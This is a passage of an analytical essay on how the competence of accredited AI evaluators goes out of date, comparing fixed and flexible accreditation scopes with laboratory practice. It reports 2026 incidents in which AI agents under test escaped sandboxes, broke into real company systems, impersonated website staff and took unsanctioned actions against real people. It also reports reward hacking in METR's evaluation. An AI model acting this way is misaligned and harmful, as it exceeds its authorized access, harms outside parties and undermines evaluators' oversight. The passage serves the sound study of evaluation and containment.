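Artificial Analysis had to change its index even faster. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* ("The leadership race in artificial intelligence") describes two revisions within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. The first removed a saturated science test and added new ones, and the second, three days later, added tests of software and office automation. Claude Fable 5.1 began the week five points ahead of Astra and ended it tied, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis also raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% to stop models from succeeding by memory, and said progress was too rapid to hold the changes for its next major version.

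All of these are public benchmarks of general ability, and an evaluator's private tests for dangerous abilities may age differently. Keeping the tasks secret should reduce contamination, but saturation is just as likely, and fewer outsiders can find broken tests.

Evaluators sometimes need a new kind of test, not just a harder version of the same task. Capture-the-flag challenges measure isolated hacking skills. To test whether a model can combine them, AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must attack in many steps. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges in AISI's latest tests. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had previously managed, in 3 of 10. Building and running a realistic network takes different skills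 from writing puzzles, so an excellent record in capture-the-flag challenges doesn't show that an evaluator can build and run a cyber range.

### What changes slowly

Much of what an assessor checks goes out of date far more slowly than this. The statistics of repeated trials are the same for every model, so an evaluator who understood them when GPT-4 came out can still apply them. For example, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6. An evaluator needs only long-established methods to see that chance alone could easily produce that gap.

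The requirement for impartiality is also stable. Payment from a developer puts the same pressure on an evaluator whichever model it is testing, although new arrangements such as embedded evaluation can threaten impartiality in new ways. The requirement to keep good records hasn't changed either, though records have become more important as scaffolds have grown more complicated.

Threat models, which describe who might cause harm with an AI model and what steps they would have to take, change more slowly than AI models do. A network attacker, for example, still has to get in, move through the network and reach something valuable. A good description of these steps can outlast many task sets and helps the evaluator decide what new tasks should measure.

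Threat models sometimes need a new entry, however. In November, Epoch published an incident report on three events in October 2026, during a third-party evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. AI agents under test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Evaluators now have to treat the model they are testing as a possible attacker on outsiders, and they need the skill to contain it. This was a minor concern when models could only answer questions.

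### Steady growth on Epoch's index

The Epoch index is the best evidence against constant upheaval, because its frontier sped up once and then held its new pace for about two years. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. The earlier kind of model had improved by about 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis also finds a single speedup, but dates it to April 2024 and puts the rate at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

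Steady growth lets an evaluator prepare for new models. Epoch's fitted trend puts the leading score at about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 166 to 176 for a new leader. An evaluator could begin building tasks for a model of that general level months before its release. Changes of leader also look less dramatic against this trend, since most of them are small steps along it.

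But a straight line on the index is compatible with time horizons that keep doubling. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with other measures, and constant doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An evaluator whose tasks must keep pace with the horizon would still have to make them several times longer every year.

The index also averages over many subjects, so it can rise steadily while the scores on one test jump. Between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier of the index rose by about nine points, only a little faster than its trend. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Fable 5 scored 88%. In hacking, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trends while the general index stayed close to its trend. An evaluator accredited for hacking tests could not have used the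 index to predict when its tasks would become too easy.

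## When accredited competence goes out of date

An evaluator whose hacking tasks have become too easy may still employ the same skilled people, follow the same procedures and hold a valid certificate. Its competence was real when assessors confirmed it but is now *out of date*, meaning it is no longer enough for the models the evaluator now tests.

An evaluator's competence can be out of date for one claim and good enough for another, because each claim requires a different minimum level of competence. A saturated task set, for example, can still show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes something similar for AI systems in use. The evidence behind a decision decays at a different rate for each system, and re-certification becomes necessary when the evidence falls below the minimum the decision needs.

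### Wrong results, lost competence and expired certificates

A single wrong result is poor evidence that an evaluator's competence has gone out of date. An evaluator with current methods will sometimes produce one, through a slip or through chance in a small number of runs. An evaluator with outdated methods can still get the right result, for example when it tests a weak model that its old tasks measure well. Repeated errors in the same direction would be better evidence.

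An evaluator's competence goes out of date when the models change while the evaluator stays the same. This differs from losing competence through a change inside the evaluator, such as the departure of its only biologist. An evaluator can hire another biologist, but if a method no longer works, a replacement may not exist yet.

An accreditation's expiry date is a poor guide to whether an evaluator is still competent. An evaluator whose accreditation lapsed last month is probably as good as it was the month before, while one with three years left may be using a test that no longer works.

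Results can also go out of date while the evaluators who produced them remain competent. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines audits of bias in language models that companies run on their own servers. Of the four models in the original audit, the companies had retired two, removed one from the access route the auditors used and scheduled the last for shutdown. No contract guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. The bias reappeared in the successor models at different sizes, and in one case affected a different decision, so the original figures no longer applied, although the auditors' knowledge of what to look for was still useful.

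### Three layers of competence

Competence includes skills that age at very different rates, and it helps to separate them into three layers.

*General laboratory practice* covers impartiality, training, record-keeping, statistics and the habit of validating a method before using it. It lasts for many years.

*Command of a family of methods* means knowing how to build, run and interpret one kind of test, such as written questions, capture-the-flag challenges or simulated networks. People who have written good capture-the-flag challenges can usually write harder ones. This skill might last a few years, though the field is too young to be sure. It stops being enough when models start doing things that no test of that kind can measure.

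*The validity of one method for one generation of models* is the shortest-lived layer. Judging by the benchmarks already described, it lasts from a few months to a little over a year. The method includes the task set, scaffold, budget and grader, and any of them can fail. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied practitioners who used AI agents to probe other AI systems for failures. They wanted to know whether the agent that wrote the probes reflected current attack techniques and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. If the agent finds fewer failures than last time, the system may have improved, or the attacks may be outdated. An evaluator that mistakes outdated attacks for improvement will report a safety gain that hasn't happened.

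Assessors find general laboratory practice easiest to examine because they have long experience of it in other fields. But readers of an evaluation mostly need to know whether a particular test worked on a particular model. Good general practice should help with that too, because a laboratory that routinely checks its methods should notice when one fails. The dispute over whether accreditation can keep up is mainly about how far laboratories can be relied on to notice such failures.

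### The mismatch argument

Brundage and colleagues use the term "temporal mismatch" for the problem that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They are writing about standards for auditing developers. Applied to the accreditation of evaluators, the argument has four premises:

1. Accreditation attests an evaluator's competence for a stated scope.
2. Frontier evaluation methods lose their validity within months.
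3. The accreditation body looks at the evaluator only at long intervals.
4. People who use the results take the accreditation as current.

Conclusion: accredited results will often rest on outdated methods.

Premise 1 holds fully when the scope of accreditation lists particular tests, but only partly when the scope is flexible. A defender of accreditation could reply that competence doesn't require every method to be sound at all times, because accreditation confirms that a laboratory can do a kind of work, which includes replacing methods that have stopped working. This is right about general laboratory practice. The reply is weaker when the scope names a particular test, because the accreditation body has then confirmed that the evaluator can perform that test, and this ability is of little use once the test fails.

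Premise 2 is too broad, because comparisons made with a fixed set-up can stay valid for as long as the models fall within the range the tasks can measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's time-horizon work as a good use of a fixed set-up, with the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for every model in a batch. When METR enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models.

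Claims that a model *lacks* an ability go out of date much faster than claims that it has one. In one AISI test on a simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A test at 10 million tokens would have correctly measured what the model did with that budget but understated what it could do. Brundage and colleagues' example of a low-assurance finding is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They accept that an audit at this level can't detect abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Regulators usually want assurance that a model lacks some dangerous ability, so the premise remains important even in its narrower form.

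Premise 3 is roughly true of accreditation bodies, given how surveillance and extraordinary assessments work. But the argument also depends on nobody else repairing an outdated method between visits, and this unstated assumption is its weakest point. Evaluators can check their own methods, and developers sometimes help. For example, OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent.

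An evaluator that followed this advice could discover that its scaffold was outdated without a visit from an assessor, but it would be relying on the company under test to tell it how to test. Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. Help from developers is useful as a minimum, but it would be a poor substitute for an evaluator's own checks.

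The fourth premise, about readers, is probably false of the best-informed ones. A national AI institute would check a report's date and method before relying on it. But accreditation exists largely for people who can't do this, and a law can formalize their trust. SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, requires the state to certify them by 1 January 2028. A company or court that sees an organization on the state's list may never ask how old its tests are.

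With these corrections, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that accredited evaluators will often base claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability on outdated methods, unless they find and replace those methods between accreditation visits. How often this happens depends on how long methods stay current and how frequently anyone checks them.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. It is an illustration with assumed inputs, not a published result.

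Suppose a method's working life is random, with a mean of *m* months, and someone checks the method every *T* months. If it has failed, the evaluator replaces it immediately with a new one that has the same expected life. Nobody finds or repairs a failure between checks. Suppose also that an old method is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. The probability that a method is still working *t* months after a check is then e^(−t/m). Adding this up over the whole interval gives an expected working time of m(1 − e^(−T/m)) months out of *T*, so the share of time out of date is:

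1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

| Mean life of a method | Check every 3 months | Check every 12 months | Check every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30% | 68% | 83% |
| 14 months | 10% | 33% | 52% |
| 60 months | 2% | 9% | 18% |

Four months is roughly how long the time horizon for software tasks takes to double, on the slower estimate. Fourteen months is how long FrontierMath Tier 4 took to saturate, and 60 months is a guess for a slow-moving field of testing.

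The result depends only on the ratio of *T* to *m*. For a method to be out of date no more than a tenth of the time, someone would need to check it about every 13 months if methods last 60 months on average, every three months if they last 14, and every 26 days if they last four. Yearly surveillance therefore suits the slow-moving field quite well, but it would leave a frontier evaluator's methods out of date for a third of the time or more if nobody else were checking.

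Some of the model's assumptions understate how often accredited methods are out of date. The model assumes that every check covers the method and detects any failure. Under the four-year rotation described earlier, a method with a mean life of 14 months would be out of date 72% of the time. The model also assumes that a replacement takes no time to build. If it took three months, the 33% in the middle of the table would rise to about 39%.

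The assumption about age could also be misleading, because task sets tend to saturate gradually. If every method lasted exactly 14 months, each would pass its yearly check in month 12 and fail in month 24, so it would be out of date for 10 of the 24 months, or 42% of the time. The share of results that are out of date may be higher, since evaluators do much of their work when a new model arrives, which is also when methods tend to fail.

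The assumption that nobody repairs anything between checks is too pessimistic for a good evaluator. If an evaluator tested its own methods every three months, the 3-month column would apply even if assessors came every two years.

### An evaluator of chat models receives an agent

Suppose an evaluator is accredited to test chat models by asking written questions and grading the answers. A developer now asks the evaluator to test an agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps.

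Much of the evaluator's competence carries over. Its statistics and records are as good as before, and its questions still measure what the model knows. But it may never have built a scaffold or had to check how a model got its answers. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the raw successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes came from *reward hacking*, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring, and removing them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several agents adds many more sources of variance to the result.

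When an evaluator is asked to test agents, whether its accredited competence is out of date depends on how the accreditation body worded the scope. If the scope is "written-question tests of language models", agent tests fall outside it, and the evaluator has never shown that it can run them. If the scope is "capability evaluation of general-purpose AI models", agent tests fall inside it, and the competence that satisfied the assessors is no longer enough. The evaluator's skills are the same in both cases, but a broad scope can hide the gap in them. A narrow scope makes the gap visible but leaves the evaluator without accreditation for the work that customers now want.

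### A test set that has leaked into training data

An evaluator may write a good set of biology questions that later end up, with the answers, in the text a developer uses to train its next model. The evaluator runs the test exactly as before, but the model may now be answering from memory. An agent with web access doesn't need to have trained on the questions if it can find the answers online during the test.

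Leaked test questions remain valid for models trained before the leak. An evaluator could test an old model and a new one on the same afternoon and get a valid result only for the old one. A method is therefore valid only for particular models, and no one can state its expiry date in advance.

A competent evaluator can look for leaks. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and testing whether a model can reproduce details specific to a task before solving it. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding *canary data*, distinctive material that later helps show whether a model trained on the test. An evaluator that finds a leak and withdraws the questions has lost one method but is still competent in that family of methods. An evaluator with no procedure for finding leaks already lacked some competence before the leak, and an assessor could have discovered this at any visit by asking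 to see the procedure.

The direction of the error also affects how likely it is to be discovered. If questions leak from a test of dangerous knowledge, the model looks more dangerous than it is, so the developer has a reason to dispute the score and the error may come to light. If questions leak from a test of safeguards, the developer might have trained the model to refuse those specific questions, in which case the model would look safer than it is and the developer would have no reason to dispute the score.

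Even a careful evaluator can't always keep its questions secret. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send its questions there. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on evaluation material without the evaluator's consent. How long the evaluator's method stays useful depends partly on whether the developer honors that commitment, and an accreditation body has no authority over the developer.

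### Test environments that newer models outgrew

A test of hacking ability needs an environment where the model can attack things without affecting anyone outside. In the summer of 2026, developers and AISI disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

OpenAI's disclosure came first. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that experimental OpenAI models left a sealed environment without human direction and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer to a test. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.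 In early August, AISI disclosed an incident in its own testing.

Not all of these cases are examples of out-of-date competence. OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular had intended to isolate its tests from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. This would be a mistake with any generation of models, but it is more serious with more capable ones, since a weak model might not have used the connection.

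AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed part of the system. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

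This fits the definition of out-of-date competence closely, though not perfectly. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, which probably pushed it toward forbidden ones. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the skill to restrict access, but its judgment that this test didn't need such controls had gone out of date.

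Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the companies building the technology. If so, ordinary accreditation might have helped, because assessors are good at finding carelessness. That is plausible for a misconfigured environment but less so for AISI, which described its configuration as common practice in frontier evaluations. No accreditation body is known to have accredited AISI for this work, but an assessor who visited in the spring, with technical experts from the same small field, would probably have accepted the configuration. Assessors can compare a laboratory with the best current practice, which in this case was out of date.

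The incidents also exposed a weakness in tests of model behavior. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution, but it still considers the most worrying behaviors hard to identify reliably before release.

Repairs came much faster than an accreditation schedule would have required. The behavior at AISI began on 25 July and was revealed by a general security alert on 28 July. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovery, then began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and had resumed them with new safeguards by 31 August. An assessor on a yearly schedule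 would most likely have seen the environment either before the failure or after the repair.

However, a fix at one organization doesn't automatically reach the others. The October events described in Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* happened after AISI had published its lessons for other evaluators, during a third party's evaluation of alignment, not hacking.

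## Fixed and flexible scopes

After the incidents of summer 2026, AISI and Anthropic began changing their test set-ups within days or weeks. A laboratory with a narrowly worded scope could change its methods just as fast, but might wait months before it could claim accreditation for the new ones. The *flexible scope*, a partial answer to this problem, has existed for more than twenty years. It sets out the kinds of change a laboratory may make on its own authority.

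### Definitions and origin

Since 2017, ISO/IEC 17011 has defined a flexible scope as one that allows a laboratory "to make changes in methodology and other parameters" within the competence that the accreditation body has confirmed. It does not define a fixed scope. *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (EA-2/15; European Accreditation, 2023) defines a fixed scope as a clearly defined description of the specific activities for which a body holds accreditation.

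UKAS lets medical laboratories with fixed scopes make some changes without applying for an extension, such as using a reformulated test kit or adding genes to a panel. It says this doesn't give them a flexible scope, which requires additional processes and competence.

According to Sitaras, in *Flexible Scope for Laboratories Performing Official Plant Test Diagnosis*, accreditation bodies allowed flexible scopes in pharmaceutical analysis, doping control and pesticide testing long before the issue had a name. New substances keep appearing in all these fields. *The flexible scope of accreditation* (Steffen, 2002) discussed an earlier EA document, EA-2/05, which described ways to keep rigid scopes from slowing laboratories' responses to customers. The new methods Steffen had in mind used the same measurement principles as the old ones, a condition that remains in later rules. A 2017 EU regulation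 on official food and plant-health controls, which Sitaras quotes, allows an official laboratory's scope to include new methods on the basis of the laboratory's own validations, before any specific assessment.

EA argues for flexible scopes because listing the activities a laboratory can perform is different from defining its competence to apply its knowledge to other activities. An accreditation body should first work out what the laboratory is competent to do and then describe it, so that the limits of the description don't determine what it accredits.

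### What the laboratory must show first

EA's members don't have to offer flexible scopes, but those that do must follow EA-2/15. A laboratory qualifies only if it has demonstrated a design process that it can apply to work it has not done before. In this process, the laboratory determines the requirements for the new test, develops the test, validates that the planned test will meet the requirements, and verifies afterwards that it did.

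In its policy GEN 4, UKAS (2019) asks for documents before the assessment, including the laboratory's procedure for introducing methods, its criteria for the staff who develop and authorize them, the staff's competence records, and a worked example of a method that has gone through the procedure. UKAS replaced this edition in November 2024, so some details may have changed. UKAS has no history with a new applicant, so it may grant a fixed scope first and review several examples before allowing flexibility. A laboratory without live examples can point to earlier extensions of its fixed scope, which give UKAS confidence if they needed no further corrections.

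The Irish policy, INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024), allows a laboratory to apply for a flexible scope only after its first successful surveillance visit. The laboratory must give at least six months' notice, and INAB makes the assessment during a scheduled surveillance visit. If visits are yearly, this would be the second one, about two years after the first accreditation. At the pace Epoch AI recorded, about 15 new models would take the lead in that time, while a new evaluator still had a fixed scope.

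Working in a new field also counts against an applicant for a flexible scope. EA tells accreditation bodies to consider how familiar they are with the activity, because with emerging activities "the competency requirements may not yet be fully known". UKAS considers the maturity of the market sector. Both factors would weigh heavily against the first frontier evaluators to apply, so an accreditation body that followed its own rules carefully might refuse flexibility to the laboratories that need it most.

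### How a laboratory introduces a method

One of UKAS's examples is a chemistry laboratory with a standard method for finding a range of pesticides in soil. A customer asks it to look for a pesticide that the method has never covered.

The laboratory first decides whether the request falls within its flexible scope. If it does, EA requires the laboratory to tell the customer how the request will affect price and timing, and that it can't issue an accredited report until it has established the new test. The laboratory also confirms that it has the staff and equipment for the work. INAB does not allow the laboratory to subcontract it.

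The laboratory then validates the method, or verifies it if it is adopting a published method unchanged. INAB lets the extent of this work vary with the change, so a new type of sample may need more evidence than a small extension of the measuring range. INAB normally expects the laboratory to pass a proficiency test before it reports accredited results, and has a separate policy for cases where no test is available in time. The laboratory may validate the method while it tests the customer's sample, as long as it finishes the validation before it issues the report.

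An authorized person then approves the method, and the laboratory adds it to its list of current methods. UKAS requires the report to state that the result falls within the flexible scope. If the validation fails, the laboratory has to find out why and tell the customer that it can't issue an accredited report in the meantime. It may also have to narrow its scope, in which case it must inform the accreditation body.

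A flexible scope removes the wait for an assessor but none of this work. Sitaras states that it doesn't justify fewer repetitions in a validation study and changes only how the accreditation body assesses the laboratory's new competence. An AI evaluator that needed three months to build and validate a new task set would still need three months, but it would avoid the application, assessment and corrections, which could take about six months under UKAS's fixed-scope procedure.

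### The accreditation body's later review

UKAS and the laboratory agree on how soon the laboratory must report each new method. After granting a flexible scope, UKAS may ask between normal visits for records of the first methods the laboratory authorizes, and for the validation records of any later method it selects. Before each visit, the laboratory sends a list of what it has done under the flexible scope, and the assessors examine a sample.

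Under INAB, the laboratory instead submits the list as an application to extend its scope before each yearly visit. If the assessors are satisfied, INAB moves the tests into the fixed scope. The laboratory's own decisions are therefore provisional for up to about a year.

If UKAS finds that a laboratory has authorized methods it shouldn't have, it can suspend flexibility for one activity, revoke flexibility entirely or suspend the whole accreditation. The laboratory must also write to every customer directly affected, explaining why its earlier reports were outside its accreditation. Such notice would be a weak remedy in frontier evaluation, because a developer may have relied on the report to release a model months earlier. In overseeing AI evaluators, UKAS's power to call for records between visits would probably be more useful than its sanctions.

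### New principles and new fields

The most important limit on a flexible scope is that the laboratory can't use it to introduce a new measurement principle. Sitaras states this as a general condition. UKAS applies it to any activity whose key components the laboratory hasn't yet shown it can perform, such as a new analytical technique. In these cases, the laboratory would have to apply for an ordinary extension of its scope.

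EA also does not let a laboratory use flexibility to enter a field that comes under a different accreditation standard, or to go outside the boundaries of its scope, without the same assessment that a fixed scope would require.

INAB goes further and allows only four kinds of change. The examples in this table are illustrations, not INAB's.

| Change INAB allows | Example in a water laboratory | Nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation |
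|---|---|---|
| Wider range of measurement | Measuring lower concentrations of lead | Adding harder tasks of the same kind |
| New parameter or test | Measuring a second metal with the same technique | Measuring another hacking skill with the same kind of task |
| New matrix (the material tested) | Testing river water as well as tap water | Testing a different type of model |
| New equipment or kit, same underlying method | Replacing an instrument with a newer one of the same type | Updating the scaffold without changing how it works |

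Even within these four, INAB excludes much. A significant change to any part of the process, from preparing the sample to detecting the result, counts as a change of technique. A laboratory that automates a manual test must apply for an extension, even if the underlying technique stays the same. INAB also requires its own assessment before it first accredits a laboratory to test for Category 3 organisms, such as *E. coli* O157. Withholding flexibility where a mistake would do the most harm is reasonable, but by the same reasoning an accreditation body might withhold it from tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

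Accreditation bodies also disagree about how to treat a fast-changing technique. INAB treats new technology as a reason for caution and excludes whole-genome sequencing from flexible scopes "at present". UKAS treats frequent change as a reason to stop assessing each change in advance, and its October 2025 policy encourages flexible scopes for laboratories with many genomic tests. Both positions are reasonable, but UKAS's is easier to defend in genomics, where many laboratories already have years of accredited work. UKAS also warns that it may not be able to assess applications outside the annual visit, because it has few technical assessors.

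### Plant pests

Plant-health laboratories found fixed scopes limiting because they may have to test thousands of combinations of pest, host plant and plant part. Petter and McMullen (2017), in *Summary of the EPPO Workshop on Flexible Scope*, explain that the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) recommends that countries regulate more than 300 pests as quarantine pests. A single pest can have many hosts. One nematode, for example, attacks more than 1,200 plant species. Pests also find new hosts when they reach new areas.

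In June 2017, 46 laboratory managers, quality managers and accreditation staff from 24 countries met in Wageningen to compare their experience. EPPO had expected the workshop to identify the main components of a new standard on flexible scopes, but the participants preferred to revise two existing standards on quality and accreditation. In 2018, EPPO approved the revisions, which included flexible scopes and a risk analysis to guide validation.

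At another workshop in 2019, some laboratories with fixed scopes reported that audits every 18 months caused important delays in updating their accreditation. Participants agreed that a flexible scope let laboratories change their list of accredited tests faster. But EPPO recorded that it was "not a complete solution" for laboratories that had to perform all official tests under accreditation, because it hardly reduced the validation data they needed. National rules also still varied widely. Some countries had no flexible scopes, some required a minimum number of years with a fixed scope first, and some accepted direct applications. *Document on Flexible Scope Developed by the EPPO Panel on Diagnostics* (McMullen, 2015) had already reported complaints about this lack of harmonization from a 2014 workshop.

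Sitaras distinguishes testing for a named pest from diagnosing an unknown problem, where an expert chooses which tests to run and interprets them together. In his view, a flexible scope can't cover diagnosis. Much frontier evaluation resembles diagnosis, especially open-ended probing by experts. INAB likewise leaves "opinions and interpretations" out of its policy. On those terms, an evaluator with a flexible scope could report as accredited that a model solved 40 of 60 hacking challenges. Its conclusion that the model would give criminals little help would fall outside the scope, because it is an interpretation.

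### SARS-CoV-2

The COVID-19 pandemic provides better evidence about speed, because laboratories everywhere needed the same new test at once. Source Molecular Corporation, a laboratory in Florida, introduced tests for the virus in wastewater, in air and on surfaces on 21 May 2020. A2LA (2020) reported that the laboratory's existing flexible scope covered them and that no other A2LA-accredited laboratory was doing this kind of testing.

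Laboratories with fixed scopes had to apply to extend them. UKAS's *Guidance on application for accreditation to include COVID-19 testing* (2020), issued on 19 June, set out the process. In a later version, UKAS told applicants it would work with health authorities to decide which requests had priority. In Botswana, a two-person team assessed the Diagnofirm laboratory by video on 8 December 2020. The assessors watched a scientist perform the test and raised no findings, according to SADCAS's *Diagnofirm Medical Laboratories Gaborone Accredited for COVID 19 Testing* (2024). Sweden's accreditation body, Swedac (2022), added methods for the virus to the scope of Iceland's national university hospital in June 2022, more than two years into the pandemic.

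These dates aren't directly comparable because the laboratories were in different countries, did different kinds of testing and may have applied at very different times. The comparison shows that a flexible scope could bring a new test under accreditation within months of a new threat, but not whether Source Molecular's tests were as good as Diagnofirm's, which an assessor had watched.

Flexible scopes don't help an organization that has no accreditation yet. *SARS-CoV-2 detection by a clinical diagnostic RT-LAMP assay* describes how the Francis Crick Institute in London set up a testing facility but could not get it accredited in the time available. The RT-LAMP team instead followed equivalent procedures under the supervision of an accredited laboratory that already had a test for the virus in its scope. New AI evaluators could do the same if there were an accredited evaluator to supervise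 them.

According to *Minimal requirements for ISO15189 validation and accreditation of three next generation sequencing procedures*, laboratories tracking a fast-changing virus need to update their reagents and databases regularly, and any major change, even to a software version, requires a complete new validation. AI evaluators change their software much more often than these laboratories do.

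### Two specimen scopes for a hacking evaluator

The two scopes below are invented examples for an evaluator that tests whether AI models can hack. The judgments that follow are inferred from the published rules and are not decisions by any accreditation body.

| Element | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| Item tested | General-purpose AI models that can use tools | General-purpose AI models that can use tools |
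| Property measured | Share of 60 challenges solved | Success at hacking tasks of stated difficulty |
| Method | Procedure CY-01, with task set A (version 2), scaffold version 1.4, ten attempts per challenge and a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt | Automated runs by a single agent on capture-the-flag challenges in a sealed environment, scored by program, with staff review of transcripts |
| Changes allowed without prior assessment | None | New or harder challenges of this kind, and changes to scaffold, settings and budget, after validation under the evaluator's own procedure |
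| Current methods | As listed above | On the evaluator's published list |

The evaluator now faces four changes.

| Change | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| A new model on the same tasks | No prior assessment | No prior assessment |
| A new scaffold | Prior assessment | None for most changes, but probably for a new type of agent |
| A replaced task set | Prior assessment | None if the tasks are of the same kind |
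| A move from hacking to biology | Prior assessment | Prior assessment |

New models are the most frequent change in frontier evaluation, but they do not require a change to either a fixed or a flexible scope, because a model is the item tested, like a new water sample. This is true even if the model has made the tasks too easy, so the evaluator has to catch that problem itself.

Under the fixed scope, which names version 1.4, an evaluator that wants to use a new scaffold has to apply for an extension. Under the flexible scope, it can validate the new scaffold and continue. INAB's broad definition of a technique creates some doubt about this, because a scaffold controls what information the model receives and how much of its ability the test brings out, much as an extraction step controls how much pesticide comes out of the soil. A large change in scores doesn't settle the question, since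 better extraction also raises a pesticide reading without changing the measurement principle. Retaining the model's reasoning between requests, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, would probably count as a modification. Running hundreds of cooperating agents probably wouldn't, since the evaluator has shown only that it can run a single agent and interpret its results.

Replacing the task set again requires an assessment under the fixed scope. Under the flexible scope, UKAS's 2019 policy would allow the evaluator to write new challenges, because the evaluator has already shown that it can perform each component of the method. Adding cyber ranges would require an extension, because the evaluator hasn't shown that it can build a realistic network. INAB might be stricter. For PCR tests, it allows commercial kits in flexible scopes but excludes methods a laboratory has developed itself.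 If it took the same view of AI evaluation, almost no frontier evaluator could replace its own task set under a flexible scope.

An evaluator with a flexible scope for hacking tests of AI models couldn't use it to add biology tests, because they would fall outside the scope's boundaries. EA's rule about a different accreditation standard wouldn't stop the evaluator, since both kinds of test would come under ISO/IEC 17025. If the accreditation body had defined the scope as "dangerous capabilities of AI models" instead, the evaluator could argue that it already covered biology. UKAS guards against this by requiring a laboratory to show competence across the full range of its flexible scope before granting it, so an evaluator without biologists shouldn't get such a broad scope.

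Whether a change falls within a flexible scope depends on what counts as a measurement principle, and AI evaluation has no agreed list of them. Chemists can distinguish analytical techniques by the physics involved. An AI evaluator could claim that all its tests share the principle of giving a model tasks and counting successes, which would put almost any change within scope. An accreditation body would need to set narrower categories before granting the first flexible scope, and experts might reasonably disagree about what those categories should be.

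### What customers and foreign authorities can see

Critics of flexible scopes can point out that nobody outside the laboratory knows exactly what the accreditation covers. Swedac's *Accreditation with flexible scope* acknowledges that the scope on the agency's website doesn't always match the one the laboratory presents. A foreign regulator that looks up an evaluator could find a general description of hacking tests but not which tasks or scaffold the evaluator used last month. EA still requires its members to treat results under fixed and flexible scopes as equally reliable.

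Accreditation bodies usually require a laboratory with a flexible scope to keep a current list of its methods, and the published scope must refer to that list. The list is useful to outsiders only if they can get it. EA (2019) required laboratories to make it public. The 2023 edition requires them only to provide it on request, and allows exceptions for a good reason. INAB still requires a public list, while Swedac requires the laboratory to show it to any customer who asks. An AI evaluator might claim an exception on the grounds that publishing its tasks would spoil them, but it could publish the name, version and date of a task set without revealing any questions.

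SSAIB, a British certifier of security and fire-protection companies, has used a flexible scope for a fire-alarm scheme. Certificates issued under this process carry a warning that SSAIB may withdraw them if UKAS later decides that SSAIB should not have granted certification (SSAIB, *Flexible scope*). With a similar warning on an AI evaluation report, a regulator would know that no assessor had yet looked at the method.

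EA also argues that fixed scopes are less transparent than they seem, because customers often struggle to understand long technical lists. That is fair, since few people would know what "task set A, version 2" meant. But a specialist at a foreign institute could ask about that version, and would have nothing specific to ask about if the scope listed only "hacking tasks".

INAB's template for the list has columns for the test, the type of sample, the technique, the equipment and the date of each change. It has no column for the date when someone last confirmed that the method still worked, which is what the reader of a hacking evaluation would most need to know. EA lets accreditation bodies specify further details for the list, so they could add this date without waiting for a new standard.

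## Whether the ability to adapt can be accredited

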